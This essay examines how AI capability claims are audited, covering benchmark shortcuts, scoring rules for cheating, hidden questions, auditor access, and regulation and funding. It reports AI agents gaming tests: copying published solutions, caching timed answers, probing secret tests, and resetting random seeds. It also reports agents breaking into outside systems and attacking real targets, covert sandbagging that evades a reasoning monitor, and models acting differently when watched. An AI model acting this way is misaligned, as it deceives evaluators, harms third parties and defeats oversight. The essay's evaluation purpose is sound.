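A developer that knows what kind of questions to expect can train its system on thousands of similar ones. This training raises the score on new questions in the same style as much as it would on old ones. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the claim. A system trained on the output of a certain task generator has become better at that generator's tasks, but if the claim is about programming in general, the score may be far too high.

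An auditor can check whether a system relies on a familiar task format by writing some of the tasks in an unannounced format. Suppose the system solves 42 of 50 tasks in the familiar format and 30 of 50 equally difficult tasks in the new one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the format made no difference. The new tasks must still fall within the claim, or the developer can fairly object that the auditor tested something else. It is hard to make the two sets equally difficult, so the auditor should compare their difficulty beforehand on people or other systems.

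### Shortcuts through the test environment

A system that can use files, programs and the web may be able to earn a high score without doing the task. Shao and colleagues call a test protocol valid only if success requires the ability the test is meant to measure. They divide a failure of validity into three steps: the test makes a shortcut available, the system uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. An auditor needs evidence of the last step before calling a score misleading, and of all three before accusing a system of cheating.

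The main risk depends on the type of test.

| Type of test | Main risk | Suggested checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions and answers | Memorised answers | Probe for contamination and replace questions |
| Simulated conversations or judges | Manipulating the simulator or judge | Test the judge and compare several simulators |
| Controlled environments with tools | Working out the environment's rules | Randomise the rules and inspect the generator |
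| Copies of real computer workspaces | Finding hidden answers or tests | Isolate those files and examine the logs |
| Live tests with repeated feedback | Learning the target from the feedback | Delay scores and limit feedback |

Shao and colleagues had a language model examine 2,385 records of test runs from 15 benchmarks. Problems were most frequent in Frontier Science, where they appeared in 331 of 494 successful runs (67%). In most of these runs, the system had found the scientific paper behind the task and copied its solution. The questions were meant to require independent reasoning, but systems with web access could answer them by searching.

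AutoLab, which tests the engineering of fast software and small models, had almost the same rate, with 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but it counted every task where a shortcut was available, whether or not the system used it. In one task, the system could read a folder containing the expected results, but it ignored them and wrote a genuine program. The figure is therefore evidence about the quality of the tests and doesn't show that systems cheated on two-thirds of them.

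The other benchmarks had rates between zero and 21.7%. Several of these figures come from runs the researchers picked because they looked suspicious, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for a whole benchmark. Four of the five test suites with no problems were internal, and some of the paper's authors work for the Chinese technology company Tencent. Outsiders can't easily confirm that those four suites are free of problems.

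In five cases the researchers could compare a score obtained through a shortcut with one obtained without it. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 is normally full marks. In the most extreme case, a grader gave full credit to an empty submission. These cases show how much a shortcut can inflate a score, but they were selected because a comparison was available, so they don't give a typical figure.

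A program can game a timed test by storing its answers before the clock starts. One speed benchmark let the system's program warm up on the same inputs used in the timed run. The program stored its answers during the warm-up and then looked them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is ordinary programming practice, so someone reading the code might not have noticed anything wrong. The auditor can prevent this by using new inputs for each timed run.

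The detection method also makes mistakes. Among 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. That is accurate enough to find weak tests, but an auditor shouldn't fail a developer on a flag alone. A person should read the log and, if possible, run the task again with the shortcut removed.

AI agents can also take shortcuts that reach outside the test environment. In July 2026, agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, so auditors need to isolate the environment from outside systems as well as from the answers.

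### How to score a system that cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counted the model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions, and that code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

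METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

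METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The wider problem of measurement remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

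The way an auditor counts cheating can also decide an ordinary audit. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25, and the pass mark is 70%. It scores 60% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the auditor discards those tasks, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The parties should agree on the rule before the test. For an "at least this able" claim, counting cheating as failure is the safest choice for the customer, and it gives the developer a reason to discourage cheating. For an "at most this able" claim, the same rule would help a system pass by cheating, so the auditor should close the shortcut and repeat the task or, if that isn't possible, treat the result as unknown.

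### Results that the developer doesn't publish

Secret questions do not prevent selective reporting. Suppose a developer hires five auditors, each of whom sets new questions and runs an honest test that a system with 60% accuracy has a 2.5% chance of passing. Such a system has about a 12% chance of passing at least one of the five tests, and the developer can publish that pass and withhold the other results. Each auditor's records would be complete but would not reveal the selective reporting, because no auditor would know about the other audits.

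Repeated attempts within a single test can also let a system benefit from luck. In another EdgeBench case, an agent playing the computer game NetHack removed the fixed random seed and made 311 attempts, which let it benefit from unusually lucky games. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts and counting all of them. To prevent developers from reporting only favourable audits, the developer and auditor would have to register each audit publicly before it starts and state afterwards whether the system passed, failed or was withdrawn.

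### Bad questions that outsiders can't see

Keeping test questions secret also hides any errors in them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

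Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in an even larger share of the problems, 42%. In its correction of 12 June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The early sample and the later review covered different versions of the benchmark and may have used different standards, but the gap between their error rates suggests that a second expert reading misses many errors in problems this difficult.

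Wrong answer keys usually make a system look worse than it is. If a third of the problems are faulty and always count as failures, a system that can solve 85% of the sound ones will score about 57%. An audit would then reject a true claim that the system solves at least 80% and accept a false claim that it solves at most 60%. Comparisons between systems suffer less because the same faults lower every system's score, so a benchmark can rank systems fairly well and still be unsuitable for an audit with a fixed pass mark.

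Checking proofs by computer doesn't remove the problem either, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that AI wrote the formal statements for 18 of the benchmark's 68 problems, and warns that there may be errors.

Auditors can find many errors before a test by asking experts who didn't write the questions to solve them without seeing the answers. If 10% of the questions are faulty and two reviewers each independently catch 60% of the faults, both will miss the faults in 1.6% of the questions. Real reviewers often overlook the same subtle errors, so the share they miss is usually higher. Each extra reviewer is also another person who could leak the questions.

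An auditor can let others check hidden questions by publishing them after the test, along with the answers and grading rules, and treating the result as provisional for a fixed period. The published questions can no longer be used as hidden ones, but this doesn't matter if the auditor was going to retire them anyway. An auditor that wants to reuse a large set could publish a random sample instead. If 42% of the questions in a set were faulty, a random sample of 12 would almost certainly include at least one faulty question, though readers would still have to recognise the fault.

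Publishing a test's tasks doesn't ensure that their flaws are found, because someone must also have the time and a reason to look for them. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been public since August 2024, and three experts had reviewed each one before its release, but OpenAI's audit still found serious flaws in dozens of them in 2026.

A developer has a strong reason to look for faulty questions, but only among those its system failed. Suppose a system scores 66 out of 100 and the pass mark is 70%. The developer shows that six of the questions it failed were faulty. Without them, the score is 66 out of 94, or 70.2%, and the system passes. An independent reviewer then finds four faulty questions among those the system got right. With those removed too, the score is 62 out of 90, or 68.9%, and the system fails. The auditor should therefore have someone independent review every question, including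 those the system got right, before changing the result.

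## Whether outside auditors can test deployed models

Anyone with an account can give a deployed model new problems and a deadline, but the result reflects the whole product, including its refusals and filters. To measure what the model could do without those protections, an auditor needs a version that usually only the developer can supply. Outside auditors have tested such versions, mostly by agreement with the developer and often for only a few days.

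Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank access by how much of a model an evaluator can examine, from sending questions to reading all of its weights. In practice, an audit depends just as much on which version of the model the auditor gets, how long they have it, and what they may publish.

### What a public account measures

Developers train a model to refuse some requests. They often add classifiers, separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A tester with an ordinary account faces all of these protections, so when the product doesn't complete a task, the tester often can't tell whether the model was unable to do it or one of the protections stopped it.

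OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, but the released version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI plans to give vetted users fuller access later through a programme called Daybreak. An outsider who tested the released version on advanced cyber tasks might record a success rate near zero. That result would fairly measure what ordinary users get, but it would be weak evidence of what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the protections.

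OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each of four biology tests. The first counts refusals as failures, and the second counts them as successes, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI compares both scores with a threshold based on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
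| Virology problems (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge gained by experience (60) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Refusals could change the verdict only in the third test. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. If the model had answered every question, it would have scored between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the 80% threshold. It was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, but that figure may be too high if the refused questions were harder. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, found two models that refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets and still scored well on the rest.

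Protections matter much less for tasks that a developer has no reason to block. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where a perfect score is 1, Astra scored 0.40 and a version without the usual refusals scored 0.35. An auditor checking a claim about programming or mathematics may therefore lose little by using the public product.

A public account also lets outsiders repeat a developer's own tests. OpenAI configured its test of Astra on a set of health questions wrongly and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. Outsiders who repeat a test can catch such errors if they know exactly how the developer ran it.

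### Whether the auditor gets what other users get

A developer can treat an auditor's account differently from other accounts without meaning to interfere with the test. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An auditor who sends hundreds of questions about viruses or computer intrusions could easily look like such a user, and would then test a more cautious product than most people use.

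A model may also behave differently depending on who appears to be using it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the effect harder to detect.

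An auditor could use an anonymous account, but an AI agent may work out the auditor's identity from its surroundings. AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide its own involvement. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its staff.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, because records of ordinary use are good evidence of how a product behaves now, while new challenges are better for finding out what it could do.

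The auditor also has to know that the model stays the same during the test. OpenAI notes that its reported scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Suppose a provider replaces a model halfway through a 100-task audit, and the old version solves 80% of such tasks while the new one solves 70%. The expected score is 75%, which matches neither version's success rate. Finishing the audit in a day instead of a month makes such a change less likely. An auditor can also ask for a fixed version number, but without technical proof they still have to trust the provider's label.

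### Costs, limits and legal risks

Futurum gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, a question with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs six cents, so the 30,000 queries needed to find a 1-in-10,000 fault would cost $1,800. A long programming task that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30. A hundred such tasks would cost $3,000, which most auditors can afford, but 30,000 would cost $900,000.

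A tight computing budget can also lower a system's score, as AISI confirmed for AI agents. Usage limits restrict the size of a test. If an account allowed 200 questions a day, a 30,000-question test would take 150 days, and the provider might update the model several times in that time.

The tester could open more accounts or try to get past the safeguards, but a developer's terms of use may forbid both. The developer could then close the accounts or threaten legal action, even if the tester meant well. At an October 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog, many speakers wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that AI testers lack the settled rules security testers have about whom to tell about a software flaw and when. A flaw in one company's model may also affect every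 business that builds on it, so it isn't obvious whom to tell first.

A safe harbour would protect people who test the public product, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to turn off a classifier, provide the model's full reasoning or extend a deadline. An auditor needs an agreement with the developer to get those things.

### Tests under an agreement

Under an agreement with OpenAI, SecureBio tested Astra before its release. SecureBio received several versions, including two with safeguards and one, called "bio-railfree", that OpenAI prepared to answer biological questions without the usual refusals. OpenAI also turned off its classifiers for the capability tests.

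This allowed SecureBio to measure things it couldn't have measured through a public account. On a task that required rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, the version without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also independently checked one of OpenAI's results. It found that Astra answered 57.8% of its virology questions correctly, excluding refusals. That is close to OpenAI's score of about 60% when calculated the same way, although the two tests may have used slightly different versions of the model.

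The main limit was time. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to five, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit but then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

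If a team can run and grade 25 long tasks a day, it can complete 100 in four days and 500 in 20. For a system that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 4.4 with 500. More time also lets evaluators improve their prompts and tools, read the records and investigate odd results. Although a shorter deadline for the system can make a test more informative, giving the auditor less time usually makes it worse.

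Agreements also determine what the public learns. SecureBio publishes its own reports when it considers disclosure safe. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings, and it states whether the removals affect its conclusions. But these principles don't bind developers, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review for that company.

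There are good reasons to keep some results private. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes that developers publish some findings from biology tests, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest to themselves. But readers can't tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or embarrassing. An auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to always publish the claim, the number of challenges and the verdict, even if the questions and answers have to stay secret.

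### Government tests with safeguards off

Governments have tested some of the most dangerous abilities. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations with a pre-release version of Astra, for which OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

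These figures are mainly useful for showing what the model may do if one layer of protection, its classifiers, fails. They don't describe the released product, which has the classifiers on. They also don't fully describe the model without protections, since turning off the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals the model learned in training.

An auditor can learn more by testing with the classifiers both on and off. Suppose a system completes 40 of 100 harmful tasks with them off and two with them on. The classifiers block most of these tasks, but it would be false to claim that the *model* can complete at most 5% of them. The same claim about the *product* is plausible but unproven, because two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A capability claim should therefore state which protections were on.

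Access to an unprotected version doesn't guarantee a thorough test. In a separate evaluation for Astra's system card, AISI studied whether the model could evade monitoring. AISI had limited time and didn't complete the tests in which the model acts through tools. On long simulated cyber tasks, the interface also left out up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning, which evaluators use to understand its actions.

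Removing the safeguards doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. When OpenAI told Astra to score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all such cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms on its own initiative.

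Tests without safeguards can also harm people who aren't involved in them. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a developer could reasonably cite it as a reason not to give models without safeguards to every auditor who asks.

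Government tests can also be small. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. This proves the model could complete the attack under those conditions, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. Auditors can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3.

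### Institutions that could run hidden tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that is closer to the hidden-challenge method than most audits are. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026. Experts submit original datasets and tasks, which NIST keeps from developers so that the material can't become training data. Developers submit models and receive scores they can compare with other models' scores.

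NIST plans to begin its testing programme with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It does not set out to check particular claims by developers, who join voluntarily and choose which models to submit. Repeated scores on the same data could also gradually reveal something about the answers. To turn the programme into an audit, NIST would need to specify the claim and the model version in advance, use some tasks only once, and set a time limit.

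The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. It develops shared methods and has published guidance for outside evaluators, which could help make results from different countries comparable. It does not give its members the power to demand a model from a company.

AVERI, the institute that took part in the double-blind pilot, works on standards for private auditors. In January 2026 its founder, Miles Brundage, and more than 30 co-authors proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support agreements between countries.

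A scale like this would help readers who now see only that a company "worked with external evaluators". That phrase can describe either a four-day test of a version the developer selected or a long investigation with full access. But a level on the scale describes how much assurance an audit provides, and a very thorough audit could still find that a claim is false.

Brundage expects demand for audits to come partly from large customers, who could refuse to buy an unaudited system, and from insurers, who could refuse to cover one. This demand seems most promising for testing "at least this able" claims, since a customer who pays for a programming tool has a direct interest in whether it works. Customers have less reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly affect other people.

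### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power to test models from outside. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

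The Commission could use this power to set hidden, timed challenges, though the article doesn't require it to. SecureBio belongs to a group of organisations, led by the non-profit FAR.AI, that will spend three years helping the Commission assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The group's work includes developing new biology tests and measuring how well human experts do on them.

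The Act is weaker on routine outside testing. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but NPR reports that it only recommends using third parties. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the accompanying Code of Practice requires independent assessments in some situations. The two accounts are compatible because signing the code is voluntary.

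Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which is consistent with NPR's statement in autumn 2026 that no law yet mandated third-party evaluations. The Illinois audits appear designed to check whether developers follow their safety procedures, rather than to measure their models' abilities with unseen problems. A yearly schedule also suits procedures better than models, because a model could be released and replaced between two audits. For example, OpenAI released Astra less than three months after METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

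Two California bills introduced in 2025 address the market for auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill, as introduced, would require developers to submit their models to hidden or timed tests.

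The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A company could keep its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by having one review its procedures, without letting outsiders test a model.

Audits of procedures can be valuable, but an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without finding out whether the tests were any good. Laws that aim to verify capability claims would have to guarantee auditors access to specified versions of a model, a minimum testing period and the right to choose the challenges.

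### Who pays and who chooses

Companies currently decide which outsiders may test their unreleased models, and on what terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it receives free use of their products and access to unreleased models. It has acknowledged that these benefits encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

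There is a practical case for letting developers choose and pay their evaluators. Developers profit from the models, so it seems fair that they should pay to have them checked. They also know which evaluators have the skills and security to handle a dangerous model. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against all such ties might exclude most of the people who can do the work.

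Koivula and Tlaie counter with the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically favour management.

They propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they estimated this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to rotate after working with one company for a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

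A single contribution of that size could cover AVERI's entire initial fundraising target of $13 million. Under the proposal, an auditor's next contract would also no longer depend on a favourable result. But the companies would still provide the money, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, should help start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked an assessment could threaten to leave. Rotation would also be difficult in specialised fields where only a few groups can do the tests.

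An independent fund would not give auditors more time, which is what SecureBio lacked with Astra. Even when someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the developer still has to provide the model, turn off the safeguards and keep the version unchanged. The fund would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access, so that the developer controlled neither the auditor's income nor the test conditions.
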